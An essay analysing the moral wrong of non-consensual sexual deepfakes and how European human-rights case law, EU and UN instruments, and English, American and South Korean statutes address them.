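In autumn 2017, an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Rini and Cohen (2022) point out in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* that neither the actresses nor the performers had agreed to this. By February 2018, Reddit and even the pornography site Pornhub had banned the videos. But someone had also shared an app on Reddit that let people make their own, and de Ruiter (2021) notes in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that some users used it on friends and classmates. One man described making a "pretty good" video of a girl from his high school with about 380 photographs from her Instagram and Facebook accounts.

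He needed so many because the software had to learn a face from examples. One network then produced imitations while a second compared them with genuine footage and rejected those it could tell were fake, so the imitations kept improving. Newer image generators need far fewer examples. With tools of the kind described in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024), a user can turn a holiday photograph into a nude by masking part of it and typing in what should fill the gap.

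In 2018, people posted fake tweets in which the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub, who had written about corruption in Hindu nationalist politics, seemed to support child rape. A two-minute pornographic video with her face on another woman's body followed, and thousands of people shared it on Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp. Strangers sent her clips from it along with demands for sex and threats of gang rape. One poster boasted to her about "what we spread about you" and presented it as punishment for her reporting, which suggests that this person knew the video was fake, though some of the strangers may have thought it was real.

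The security company Deeptrace reported in October 2019 that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. Citing the same report, the philosopher Claire Benn writes that 99% of those put women's faces onto the bodies of porn actors. Such counts include only videos that researchers can find, so they are a poor guide to fakes that people keep to themselves. Most of the videos showed celebrities, but Bosher (2026), in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, reports that women who are not celebrities are now the most targeted group, and that a channel on the messaging app Telegram had at least 104,852 explicit deepfakes by July 2020.

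### The gap in defamation law

A sexual deepfake that passes for real fits defamation law reasonably well. Bosher explains that in England and Wales, defamation law applies only to untrue material that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. The claimant must prove this harm as a fact, and hurt feelings do not count towards it.

The nude captioned as fake in the group chat fails this test, because it gives nobody a false belief. Such images are common. Many deepfakes appear on websites that advertise them as deepfakes, so at least the first viewers know what they are looking at. (Bosher makes this observation about passing off, a claim for traders when somebody misleads their customers, but it applies equally to defamation.)

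Labels do not always work. In May 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a deepfake of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The lips were out of sync and the last line described the video as fake, yet Rini and Cohen cite a press report that some commenters on the party's Facebook page had not realised it was fake. If someone reposts a fake nude without the caption that labelled it as fake, the person depicted may therefore gain a defamation claim against the reposter. That claim offers little help, since most people post sexual deepfakes anonymously and defamation claims are very expensive. Defamation also requires publication, so the law does not cover someone who makes a fake and shows it to no one.

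Legislators who want to cover the captioned nude need another explanation of what its maker did wrong. Lawyers and philosophers have offered several. It helps to ask whether each one also applies to a fake that the maker keeps private, and to things people should be free to make, such as drawings and satire.

### Reputation without belief, and sexual privacy

The argument from reputation is that spreading falsehoods that lower people in the eyes of others wrongs them, and that sexual deepfakes do this. The second premise is untrue of a nude captioned as fake. A defender could drop the requirement of falsehood and argue that viewers may think less of someone even when they know that person did nothing. This does happen. An employer who searches for an applicant's name and finds a fake nude may prefer a candidate without one. But a savage caricature also lowers its subject without deceiving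 anyone, so this version of the argument would threaten satire. Neither version covers fakes that are made but never shared. Bariach and colleagues think most harms from AI likenesses arise only when someone distributes them, because the person who generated the image already knows it is artificial.

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, treats sexual deepfakes as invasions of sexual privacy. In her view, people are entitled to decide who has access to their bodies and intimate lives. Someone who shows a sexual deepfake takes that decision away from the person depicted by giving them a sexual identity they did not choose, even if the body is somebody else's and everyone knows it.

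One objection to treating these fakes as privacy violations is that they reveal nothing private. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) finds that a secret deepfake made from public photographs does not fit comfortably into any of the four traditional categories of American privacy law. The maker has not intruded anywhere, disclosed a private fact or publicly put the person in a false light, and may not have used the likeness for any advantage the law would recognise. Citron's privacy argument partly survives this objection because it is about control rather than secrecy. It also has the advantage of leaving non-sexual satire alone. But an erotic drawing also gives its subject a sexual identity they did not choose, as did *Hustler*'s parody of Jerry Falwell. And because Citron stresses that the maker exhibits the image to others, it is unclear how far the argument covers a fake that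 nobody else sees.

### A say in how one is portrayed

De Ruiter starts from the idea that a person's face and voice are connected to their identity. Our identities depend partly on how other people see us, which we can normally influence through what we do and say. A hyper-realistic fake bypasses this influence. De Ruiter concludes that people have a moral right not to have others use digital data about their face or voice to portray them in ways they would reject.

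This handles the captioned nude well. The caption prevents deception, but the person would still object to the picture. De Ruiter goes further, arguing that a pornographic deepfake would wrong the person in it even if only that person ever saw it. Kirkpatrick replies that a theory based on social identity cannot explain what is wrong with a fake that only its maker sees, since the person's relations with other people do not change. That seems right, although De Ruiter could still rely on the Kantian part of the argument, that the maker uses someone merely as a means.

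De Ruiter's right doesn't cover ordinary drawings, because they are not realistic digital portrayals, but it could restrict realistic satire. In 2018 BuzzFeed published a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Trump, then split the screen to show the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the words. De Ruiter considers a deepfake acceptable if its subject consents or at least would probably not disapprove, its maker announces that it is fake, and there is no malicious intent. The Peele video meets the last two conditions. If Obama would have minded, it fails the first, as would a great deal of good political comedy.

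### Domination, and being forced to answer

Rini and Cohen identify several harms that a fake can cause even if nobody believes it. One is "virtual domination", as when Reddit users casually requested videos of a particular actress performing a particular act. Rini and Cohen see this as an extreme form of sexual objectification, in which the maker turns a real woman into a toy that does whatever the user wants. A caption saying the video is fake does not change this. The argument also seems to cover fakes made for private use, because the woman is treated the same way whether or not anyone else sees the video. But someone who commissions an erotic drawing of a real person could be doing much the same thing, which is a difficulty for the argument.

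Rini and Cohen also describe "illocutionary harm", which people suffer when someone illegitimately forces them to speak. Their example is a legend, almost certainly untrue, that the American politician Lyndon Johnson told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. Nobody would believe it, but the opponent would have to deny it. Rini and Cohen imagine the same trick with a viral deepfake. Most viewers realise it is fake and laugh anyway, but the candidate eventually has to hold a press conference about it. Being forced to respond harms the candidate even if every viewer accepts the denial.

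This describes well what may happen to the person in the group chat, who might have to discuss a nude with a partner or an employer. But the idea depends heavily on the word "illegitimately". Journalists force politicians to answer embarrassing questions every day, and a cruel cartoon can provoke a denial as easily as a deepfake can. Somebody has to decide which kinds of pressure are illegitimate before the idea can justify a law. The idea also cannot apply to a fake the maker never shows to anyone.

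In Rini and Cohen's most speculative scenario, a person sees so many slightly altered recordings of their own past that they stop trusting their memory. They cite an experiment that offers some support for this, in which researchers showed participants doctored footage of themselves appearing to cheat while gambling. Participants were prepared to confess in writing to cheating they had not done, and many invented reasons why they might have done it. This harm does require the person in the fake to take it seriously, so an honest caption would remove most of the danger.

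### The comparison with private fantasy

The philosopher Carl Öhman devised a case that removes nearly everything these arguments rely on. Someone posts pictures of themselves online, and another person uses them to make a pornographic deepfake with technology that guarantees that the subject will never find out and that nobody else can ever see it. Öhman thinks most people would still consider this wrong. Most people also accept that sexual fantasies about others are normally permissible, and these two judgments are inconsistent unless there is a morally relevant difference between such a fantasy and this video, which is hard to find.

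Öhman stops claiming that a single sexual deepfake, taken in isolation, is worse than a fantasy, and condemns the practice instead. Men make and watch most sexual deepfakes, and most of the people in them are women. The practice as a whole helps to reduce women to sexual objects, even if no single video does. Öhman also considers a man who makes realistic pornographic drawings of women he has seen that day and then destroys the drawings. Whether he does wrong depends on whether such drawings play a similar part in oppression, and Öhman does not think they do at present.

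Kirkpatrick objects that a rich, white, heterosexual Western man would also be wronged if someone secretly made a sexual deepfake of him. On this view, gender oppression explains why most sexual deepfakes are so serious, but not why making one is wrong. A further problem for human-rights law is that the right to honour and reputation belongs to individuals. If the injury lies in the practice, it falls on women as a group, which supports regulation in the name of equality but gives no individual a complaint about a particular video that nobody saw.

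Others reject the claim that fantasy and fabrication are alike. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* argues that a computer simulation of a person exists outside the user's mind, as something the user can interact with. It can also be copied or shared, which makes matters worse but is not the only concern. This is a difference, but it cannot be the whole answer, because the man's drawings also exist outside his mind.

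### Authority over one's own face

Kirkpatrick's theory deals with the private fake more directly than the others do. It begins with wrongs that do no harm. A trespasser who goes unnoticed and damages nothing still wrongs the landowner. Someone who promises not to photograph a person and then secretly does it also wrongs that person. Kirkpatrick follows the philosopher David Owens in explaining such cases by an interest in authority. It matters to people that they decide what others may do with their property, apart from any good or bad results.

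Kirkpatrick then argues that people have the same kind of interest in their faces and voices, which software can now use to create new performances. Someone who generates a performance without permission makes a decision that belongs to the person shown, and wrongs that person as soon as the file exists.

In one of the paper's examples, the objection to a fake does not depend on falsehood. A pornographic actor has made a freely available scene. Someone films a body double repeating it frame by frame, then adds the actor's face. The result shows nothing that the actor did not do and discloses nothing private. Kirkpatrick still thinks it wrongs the actor, and compares it to forging a person's signature on a cheque for money that the person really owes. A caption saying the video is fake makes no difference either, because a forger who admits to the forgery has still forged something.

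Kirkpatrick distinguishes depiction from simulation to avoid condemning too much. A customer may show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, a hobbyist may paint a celebrity, and an animator may draw a crude caricature of a politician, because in each case a person interprets the subject. Someone may also fantasise over a yearbook picture, because the fantasy stays in their head. Deepfake software instead processes the subject's own features to simulate their presence.

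The distinction protects drawings and cartoons, but it has some odd results. If the customer asked an image generator to show the stranger's haircut from behind, he would apparently wrong the stranger slightly, even though his purpose was innocent. Peele's video would wrong Obama unless he had agreed to it, while a cartoon with the same joke would not. A painter skilled enough to produce a photorealistic nude from the holiday photograph would not wrong the person in it, although that person might see no difference between the painting and the AI version.

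Kirkpatrick also concedes that people who see a private deepfake as an extension of fantasy may never share the intuition behind the theory, and offers an explanation for those who already do. This is a fair position for a philosopher, but it is harder for a government to rely on, because a government has to show why a restriction is necessary.

A narrower principle would avoid some of these difficulties. In *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Stone summarises Benn's view that any use of a person's likeness in pornography requires permission, even if AI generated the images. This principle does not cover the haircut or Peele's video, though it would still have to account for a satirical montage like Otto Mühl's *Apocalypse*. But sharing a realistic sexual image without its subject's consent is wrong on all four accounts, Citron's, De Ruiter's, Kirkpatrick's and Benn's, so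 a law confined to such images does not have to choose between them.

Kirkpatrick wants the law to protect people's authority over their own image, but the comparison with trespass suggests some restraint in how the law treats fakes created in private. English law lets a landowner sue over a harmless trespass but generally does not treat it as a crime. Some legislatures have nonetheless made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake, even without sharing it.

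### What victims and the public report

Öhman admitted having no data on whether most people would condemn the secret video. Brigham and colleagues (2024) have since provided some evidence in *Violation of My Body*. They asked 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes made of them without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed making such deepfakes, especially if they showed a sexual act, and opposed sharing them even more. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought them out. Answers varied with the respondent's gender and with who the imagined maker was.

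These results suggest that philosophers are not alone in objecting to private creation. However, they do not quite test Öhman's case, because respondents had to think about a fake they knew existed. Someone who imagines a colleague making a fake nude of them may be reacting to the thought of facing that colleague at work.

Umbach and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Respondents generally considered deepfake pornography harmful, although many knew little about it. In total, 2.2% (roughly 350 people) said they had been victims, and 1.8% admitted to some form of involvement as perpetrators. Both figures could be too low, because victims may not know that a fake exists and perpetrators have reasons not to admit involvement. The figures also predate much of the spread of easy "nudify" apps, so they are a poor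 guide to how common the problem is in 2026.

The most detailed evidence of what victims experience comes from interviews. *It's Torture for the Soul* (McGlynn and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Many described their lives as divided into before and after the abuse, and a harm that never ended because the images could resurface at any time. They also felt isolated and less free as they withdrew from other people and from the internet. The study covered intimate image abuse in general, including genuine images, so it cannot show that fakes have the same effects. But the fear that an image will resurface does not obviously depend on whether the image is real.

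People shown in sexual deepfakes give similar accounts. Bosher, drawing on earlier research, lists anxiety, post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts and a feeling of lost bodily autonomy. Noelle Martin was an 18-year-old student in Australia when she found that strangers had put her face into pornographic images, and later into videos, and posted them with her name and home address. She said she felt "degraded" and "dehumanized". Those words describe how others had treated her, and she could have used them even if every viewer had known the images were fake.

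Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed Reddit discussions started by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. Other users often offered support or discussed the ethics of what had happened, but some played down the harm or were mainly fascinated by the technology. Nobody wrote these posts to please a researcher, but they come from people who chose to post on one website, so they show which attitudes exist but not how common they are.

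Self-reports are good evidence that people suffer and how they suffer, but weaker evidence of the causes. Ayyub received rape threats along with the video, and Martin's images revealed her address to strangers, so neither woman's experience isolates the effect of the fake itself. People who volunteer for long interviews may also have suffered more than those who do not. Comparing victims of labelled fakes with victims of fakes that viewers believed would help a great deal, but neither the interviews nor the ten-country survey does this.

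Surveys cannot settle whether someone has a right over their image. A majority might disapprove of a lawful cartoon, and a person can have a right that most people think trivial. But evidence can support a claim that a restriction is necessary. For a captioned fake nude in a group chat, a government can cite the distress that victims describe and connect it with the "moral and psychological integrity" that European judges already protect. If the subject never discovers the fake, the government has no such distress to cite. It would have to argue either that private files often leak, which it could try to prove, or that making the file was itself a violation, which evidence about harm cannot show.

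## How states came to owe protection against intimate image abuse, 2008–2024

Human-rights treaties bind states, so someone who posts a fake nude in a group chat does not breach them. The person in the picture can still complain to an international court, but only about the state's conduct, for instance that its law did not cover what happened or that its police did nothing. Between 2008 and 2024 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a series of such complaints about false profiles, hidden cameras and leaked photographs. None of them concerned an AI-generated image, so the case for extending the duty to deepfakes depends on how much of the court's reasoning applies to images that are not real photographs.

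### A duty to act against private wrongdoers

Article 8 of the European Convention restricts "interference by a public authority", but the European Court has long held that effective respect for private life also requires the state to protect people from each other. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), the Court found a breach because Dutch law provided no effective criminal sanction for the rape of a girl with disabilities.

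This positive obligation must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The police must investigate properly, but they do not have to succeed, and victims have no absolute right to see a particular person convicted. States can choose how to protect private life, although their margin of appreciation narrows when one of its most intimate aspects is at stake.

The first case about online sexual material did not involve an intimate picture. In March 1999 somebody placed an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy. It described his appearance, linked to a web page with his photograph, and said he wanted an intimate relationship with a boy of his age or older. He found out when a man emailed him offering to meet. The internet provider refused to tell the police who had posted the advertisement. The Finnish courts decided that they could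 not order it to, because the law allowed such orders only for certain offences, which did not include malicious misrepresentation.

In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Finland had breached Article 8. Posting the advertisement was already a crime, but making something a crime does little to deter it if nobody can identify the offender. Finland argued that the boy could have claimed damages from the provider, but the judges thought he needed a remedy against the person who had posted the advertisement. They accepted that internet users must have a guarantee of privacy and free expression, but said that it could not be absolute.

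Finnish law classed the advertisement as misrepresentation, which is close to defamation. The European Court relied instead on the boy's "physical and moral integrity" and the danger the advertisement had put him in, so it did not need to consider whether his reputation had suffered.

The next case began in 2002, when a Swedish man hid a recording camera in a bathroom laundry basket to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter naked. Her mother destroyed the film immediately afterwards, and it was never published. A trial court convicted him of sexual molestation, but an appeal court acquitted him because the offence required him to intend that the girl find out, or at least to be indifferent to the risk. This requirement in effect excluded filming that he meant to keep secret. Sweden had no general ban on covert filming, and the girl's claim for damages also failed.

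In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach by sixteen votes to one because the girl had neither a criminal nor a civil remedy. The judges said that civil remedies can be enough, without a criminal offence, for less serious acts that harm someone's psychological integrity. They cited the court's earlier cases about photographs, including those of Princess Caroline and the Greek baby.

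### Laws that the authorities did not enforce

Azerbaijan had a criminal offence suited to the case of Khadija Ismayilova, a journalist who had reported on the business interests of the president's family. In March 2012 she received a letter with six stills from a video of her having sex, filmed with a camera hidden in her bedroom. The letter told her to stop what she was doing or be shamed. She said publicly that she would continue, and a week after the letter arrived, the video appeared online.

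Ismayilova did much of the investigating herself. She and her friends found more cameras and a second telephone line in the flat, and she tracked down an engineer from the state-owned telephone company. She said that he admitted in front of investigators to installing the line on his supervisor's instructions, and that an investigator then tore up his notes of the conversation. The government never produced a record of any formal interview with the engineer.

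In the European Court of Human Rights' *Khadija Ismayilova v. Azerbaijan* (2019), the judges had concerns that state agents were behind the filming but could not establish it beyond reasonable doubt. They still held Azerbaijan responsible for "significant flaws" in the investigation, as there was no sign that anyone had tried to trace the sender of the letter or the owners of the websites. Positive obligations are useful to victims because they allow a victim to win a case without proving who committed the abuse.

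*Buturugă v. Romania* (2020) brought online abuse into the law on domestic violence. A woman who had reported her former husband's violence also complained that he had accessed her Facebook account and copied private conversations and photographs. The authorities treated this as irrelevant to the violence and never examined it properly. The European Court found that they should have considered the two together, since a violent partner can use such intrusion to control someone.

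The same thinking shaped the case of Valeriya Volodina, a Russian woman whose former partner had abducted and assaulted her. In June 2016 someone took over her social media account, put her real name on it, uploaded her intimate photographs and a picture of her passport, and added her 12-year-old son's classmates and teacher as friends. Police in three regions passed the file around, and at one point refused to open a case because the material had appeared on social media and not in "the media". In October 2020 the police concluded that the former partner had created fake profiles with her photographs in 2018, but by then the two-year limit on prosecution had expired.

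In *Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian law gave the police the tools to investigate the abuse of Volodina. Russia had breached Article 8 because the police were slow to use them and nobody had considered how to protect her from further abuse. The court also said, for the first time in this line of cases, that publishing someone's intimate photographs could require a criminal-law response. Only two years earlier, in Volodina's first case, it had called such publication a "relatively minor offence" compared with other violence against women, as Van de Heyning (2025) points out in *Strasbourg's consolidation on technology-facilitated gender-based violence*.

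### When a civil claim is not enough

The European Court of Human Rights' *M.Ș.D. v. Romania* (2024) largely ruled out the argument that photographs alone did not require a criminal-law response. A government could still have argued this after Volodina's case, because she had also suffered death threats and GPS tracking.

The applicant was 18 when she exchanged intimate photographs with a fellow student in 2016. After they broke up, he set up fake Facebook accounts in her friends' names and sent the pictures of her to her brother, her uncle and some of her brother's friends. He also posted them on escort websites with her name and telephone number, and strangers began calling her to ask for sex.

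She complained to the police that October, but they did not question him until August 2018, when he admitted most of it. Prosecutors decided that he had not violated her private life because she had sent him the photographs willingly. They dropped a separate charge over the fake accounts in return for a public apology and sixty days of community work, describing his motive as rather childish. They also blamed her "indecent poses" for making the relationship too sexual. A court later ordered them to reopen the charge over the fake accounts, but they resisted until it was too late to prosecute.

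The European Court found that Romania had failed in both its law and its investigation. Romanian lawyers had disagreed about whether the privacy offence covered pictures that the offender had obtained with consent. The country's highest court ruled in June 2021 that the offence did cover them, and parliament created a specific offence in 2023, but the applicant's case had ended before either change. The judges held that her former partner's acts were serious enough to require a criminal-law response and that a civil claim was not an adequate substitute. They emphasised his wish to humiliate her in front of her family and the public, and the lasting effect on her mental health.

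The Court requires states to criminalise rape and the sexual abuse of children. It also requires them to criminalise publishing intimate photographs in order to degrade someone, at least when the effects are as serious as they were here. It has not said that every unauthorised intimate picture requires a criminal offence. In less serious cases a state may rely on civil law, provided that the victim can actually use it.

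Victims often cannot get an adequate remedy on their own. Volodina told the judges that the platforms had removed the fake profiles as soon as she reported them. But she could not prove who had made them, which required telephone records, internet addresses and help from abroad. The memorandum explaining Romania's 2023 law adds that civil proceedings are slow and expensive, and that a judgment binds only the parties, so it may not get a picture removed from somebody else's website. Victims would face the same problems if the pictures were fake.

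Van de Heyning criticises the judges in *M.Ș.D.* for giving states so little general guidance, and for declining to examine whether the prosecutors had discriminated against the applicant as a woman. The second criticism is strong, given what the prosecutors wrote about her. Two months after *M.Ș.D.*, in *Bazhenov and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights did find discrimination where the authorities had failed to investigate whether homophobia motivated the online exposure of people's private data, including their sexual orientation.

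### Applying the duty to fakes

The nearest thing to a fake in these cases is a video posted online in April 2013 that supposedly showed Ismayilova having sex. The woman in it was a lookalike. The European Court recorded this in its account of the facts, but its reasoning about the videos covered only the genuine ones, so it did not decide whether a false sexual video can breach Article 8.

Some of the reasoning depends on someone having used a real camera. Sweden had to protect a girl from being filmed in her bathroom, and Azerbaijan had to investigate people who had broken into a flat. The applicant in *M.Ș.D.* had trusted someone with private pictures. A person who makes a deepfake from a holiday photograph has not entered anyone's home or revealed what anyone's body looks like. A government could argue that such a fake does not touch the "most intimate aspect" of private life, and that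 states should therefore have more freedom to decide how to respond.

But much of the reasoning would also apply to deepfakes. If the Romanian student had used convincing fake nudes, he could still have sent them to her relatives and posted them on escort sites, and strangers would still have called. His purpose would have been the same, and much of the effect on her probably would have been too. In *Volodina (No. 2)* the judges repeated an earlier finding that publishing the photographs had conveyed "a message of humiliation and disrespect", which a fake can do just as well. They also treated the fake profiles as an interference with the applicant's private life in their own right. The advertisement in *K.U.* used the boy's real details, but someone else had placed it and invented the claim that he wanted a relationship. If Finland had to help a boy impersonated in words, it would be strange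 if it could ignore one impersonated in a realistic sexual video.

A state that did nothing about a believable sexual deepfake, published with the victim's name to humiliate them, would therefore probably breach Article 8. States would probably also need a criminal offence that covers such deepfakes.

The nude captioned as fake in the group chat is a harder case. Strangers are unlikely to act on it, and only a few people have seen it. The victim could rely on degradation and on control over their own image, which the judges in *M.Ș.D.* listed as part of private life. A government could answer that this is one of the less serious acts for which *Söderman* allows a civil remedy. That answer seems reasonable if the victim knows who posted the picture and can afford to sue. It would be much weaker if the poster was anonymous and the police had no power to identify them, or if the poster later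 sent the picture to the victim's parents.

*Söderman* is also the best authority for someone who discovers a fake that its maker never shared, because the court found that Sweden had breached Article 8 even though nobody had published the film. But the judges relied heavily on the girl's age, the setting and the stepfather's position of trust, none of which applies when a stranger makes a fake from public photographs. In a separate opinion, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque argued that states must criminalise filming or photographing people without consent, and that the right to one's image also covers unauthorised use of lawfully obtained pictures. His reasoning would come close to covering a private deepfake, but no other judge joined the opinion.

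*K.U.* is the most useful case for the councillor in the fake bribery video because it supports a power to identify whoever posted the video. The other cases do little to show that a state must make political forgeries a crime. None of these cases required the judges to weigh a serious claim that the material was satire or political comment. Where someone can make that claim, a court would have to return to the 2012 balancing criteria.

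### The duty in treaties and EU law

Such case law develops slowly, and only after someone has been harmed. International bodies have also tried to set out the duty in advance, and their texts differ considerably in how they treat fakes.

The Council of Europe's Istanbul Convention (2011) on violence against women does not explicitly mention online abuse, but Article 40 requires "criminal or other legal sanction" for unwanted sexual conduct that has the purpose or effect of violating a person's dignity. In October 2021 GREVIO, the group of experts that monitors the convention, adopted a general recommendation on digital violence against women. It classifies producing or sharing someone's nude or sexual images without consent, or threatening to share them, as sexual harassment under Article 40. The images it covers expressly include deepfakes.

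Article 40 is about dignity, so GREVIO's reading would cover the captioned nude whether or not anyone believes the picture. The recommendation is not binding in itself, and Article 40 lets states choose a sanction outside criminal law. GREVIO nevertheless considers that many forms of online abuse are intentional conduct that the convention requires states to criminalise. The judges in *M.Ș.D.* summarised the recommendation and cited it, with other international documents, as a further reason why Romania needed a criminal-law response. Van de Heyning is therefore not quite right to say that they made no reference to it in developing the duties under Article 8.

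The European Union's Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women and domestic violence is binding, and member states have until 14 June 2027 to put it into national law. Article 5 requires them to create three offences.

| Provision | Conduct | Material covered |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 5(1)(a) | Making it accessible to the public online without the person's consent | Images, videos or similar material showing sexually explicit activities or a person's intimate parts |
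| Art. 5(1)(b) | Producing, manipulating or altering it without consent and then making it accessible to the public online | Material that makes a person appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities |
| Art. 5(1)(c) | Threatening to do either of these things to force someone to do, accept or refrain from something | The same material |

The first two offences apply only if the conduct is likely to cause the person serious harm. Rigotti, McGlynn and Benning (2024), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse and EU Law*, welcome the article but find it too narrow in almost every respect. Their most important objection is that the second offence requires a fake to show sexual activity, while a real photograph counts if it shows intimate parts. "Nudify" apps often produce images of someone simply standing naked, which may fall outside the article. There is no obvious reason for the difference, and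 critics pointed out the gap while the EU was still negotiating the text.

The directive also requires that the material be accessible to the public. A non-binding explanatory recital says it should potentially reach a significant number of people. Rigotti and colleagues think this might include a victim's colleagues but leave out the victim's family, where the consequences can be worst. In *M.Ș.D.*, the conduct that required a criminal-law response included sending photographs to the applicant's brother and uncle. A state could therefore implement the directive word for word and still fall short of Article 8. The case of the person in the group chat may meet neither requirement, since the picture shows no sexual activity and the chat may not be public.

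Rigotti and colleagues also object to the condition of serious harm, because they believe the abuse is wrong in itself and fear that victims will have to prove their suffering in court. The recital reduces this risk a little by letting courts infer likely harm from the circumstances. The condition also has some merit, because a state has to show that a criminal limit on expression is necessary, and that is easier if the offence is confined to harmful cases. Rigotti and colleagues are probably also too quick to call a paragraph protecting freedom of expression and the arts redundant. It may be redundant for genuine private photographs, but the article also covers manipulated images, some of which are satire.

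The directive does not criminalise making a fake without sharing it. Rigotti and colleagues attribute this to the directive's legal basis, which is the EU's power over cross-border computer crime. The directive sets only a minimum, and they urge member states to criminalise creation as well.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, goes less far on this point. Article 16 requires states to criminalise the intentional distribution of an intimate image through a computer system without the depicted person's consent. It defines such an image as a visual recording of a person, made by any means, that was private at the time of the recording and in which the person still has a reasonable expectation of privacy. States may limit the offence to people who intended to cause harm.

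A deepfake does not fit that definition, although one could argue that "by any means" includes AI. The phrase describes how someone records a person, and in a deepfake there was no private moment to record. The article therefore protects the secrecy of real events but does not cover the injury a fake causes. It does not stop states from passing wider offences, as several had already done by the time the convention was adopted.

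## Laws against sexual deepfakes and whether they work, 2019–2026

Virginia and California passed the first American laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019. Virginia already punished people who shared nude images of someone in order to coerce, harass or intimidate them, and it extended that crime to fakes. Because prosecutors have to prove that intent, someone who posted a fake to amuse friends might escape conviction. California let a person shown in a fake sexual video sue anyone who knowingly disclosed it without their consent, whatever the motive. A disclaimer that the video is fake is no defence.

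Lawmakers elsewhere have faced the same choice between requiring proof of a bad motive and requiring only a lack of consent. They have also had to decide whether to criminalise only sharing or also making, requesting and even viewing. The table compares the main criminal laws on fakes of adults as of December 2026.

| | England and Wales | South Korea | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
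| Conduct | Sharing or threatening to share; making or requesting; making or supplying the tools | Making and sharing; buying, storing, possessing and viewing | Publishing online or threatening to |
| Mental element | Intentional act without a reasonable belief in consent | Intentional act; making must be against the person's will | Knowing publication without consent, with intent to harm or actual harm |
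| Defences and limits | Reasonable excuse; for tools, having taken all reasonable steps against misuse | No specific defence for satire or public interest | No offence if the content is a matter of public concern; exceptions for police work, court cases and medicine |
| Longest prison term | Six months for making; two years for sharing with bad intent | Seven years for making or sharing, and longer for profit; three for possessing or viewing | Two years for publishing |
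| Right invoked | Private life | Sexual self-determination and personality rights | None named; the harm may be psychological, financial or reputational |

None of these laws requires proof that anyone believed the fake, but they differ in how realistic the fake must be. In England, it must appear to be a photograph or film. In the United States, a reasonable person viewing it as a whole must find it "indistinguishable" from a real picture. The South Korean offence covers editing or combining recordings of someone's face, body or voice into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame, and has no express test of realism. Under that wording, Otto Mühl's collage of heads from newspapers on painted naked bodies might have been a crime.

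### Bad intent or lack of consent

English law first covered the sharing of sexual deepfakes, through the Online Safety Act 2023, which made it an offence to share an intimate image, real or fake, without consent. Sadler's *Unfounded human rights concerns thwart protection from deepfake pornography* gives the offence's starting date as 31 January 2024. Prosecutors have to prove that the victim did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe the victim had consented. The maximum sentence is longer if the defendant also wanted to humiliate the victim or obtain sexual gratification.

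It remained legal to make and keep a fake. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer who campaigned to change this, told the House of Lords that the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, had recently considered making a fake not harmful enough to criminalise. Her speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), a record of the debates.

In January 2025 the UK government proposed making it an offence to create sexual deepfakes with certain motives. Under the amendment printed in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, the maker had to be acting either to cause the victim "alarm, distress or humiliation" or for somebody's sexual gratification. Sadler, a barrister, pointed out that someone who made a pornographic fake of a friend out of curiosity would commit no crime. She contrasted the offence with arson, where prosecutors must prove an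 ulterior motive only for the more serious version.

According to a newspaper report that Sadler cites, the government had thought free expression required proof of bad intent. It soon changed its mind, and a minister told the Lords that the new offence would have "no additional intent element" (Parallel Parliament).

The change was right, both because it helps prosecutors and because requiring proof of bad intent is a poor way to protect free expression in this area. An offence based on intent to humiliate would have covered satirists, who often want to humiliate politicians. It would not have covered someone who makes a fake nude of a friend out of curiosity, even though that person isn't expressing a view about anyone.

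Sadler's human-rights argument is less convincing than her criticism of the amendment. She relies partly on reputation, which does not help the victim of a fake that deceives nobody. She also cites *Müller v. Switzerland* (1988), in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld an artist's conviction for exhibiting paintings that showed sex between humans and animals, and gave the Swiss authorities wide discretion over public morals. But Müller had shown his work to the public, while a fake kept on someone's laptop offends nobody's morals unless someone finds it. Moral offence would also justify banning pornography made by consenting adults. The rights of the person depicted are a better basis for regulation because they explain why consent matters.

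### How the British government weighed the rights

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created separate offences of making a "purported intimate image" of an adult and of requesting one. Amid the outcry over the chatbot Grok, justice minister Davies-Jones (2026) announced in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* that they would apply from 6 February 2026. Brightening, cropping or otherwise editing a real photograph is not an offence if the edit adds nothing intimate. Requesting a fake is an offence even if nobody makes it, and wherever the person asked is located. Accepting an offer to make one is also an offence.

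Prosecutors in England normally have six months after a minor offence to bring charges, which would be too short if a victim discovered a fake a year later. For these deepfake offences, they have six months from when they learn of sufficient evidence, up to three years after the offence.

The main dispute was about the defence of "reasonable excuse", which the House of Commons added for both offences and which the defendant has to prove on the balance of probabilities. Bryant (2025) defended it for the government in *Response to the letter dated 28 February*, addressed to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. He said it might be needed for developers who test whether an image generator will produce unlawful pictures, and for a small amount of satire.

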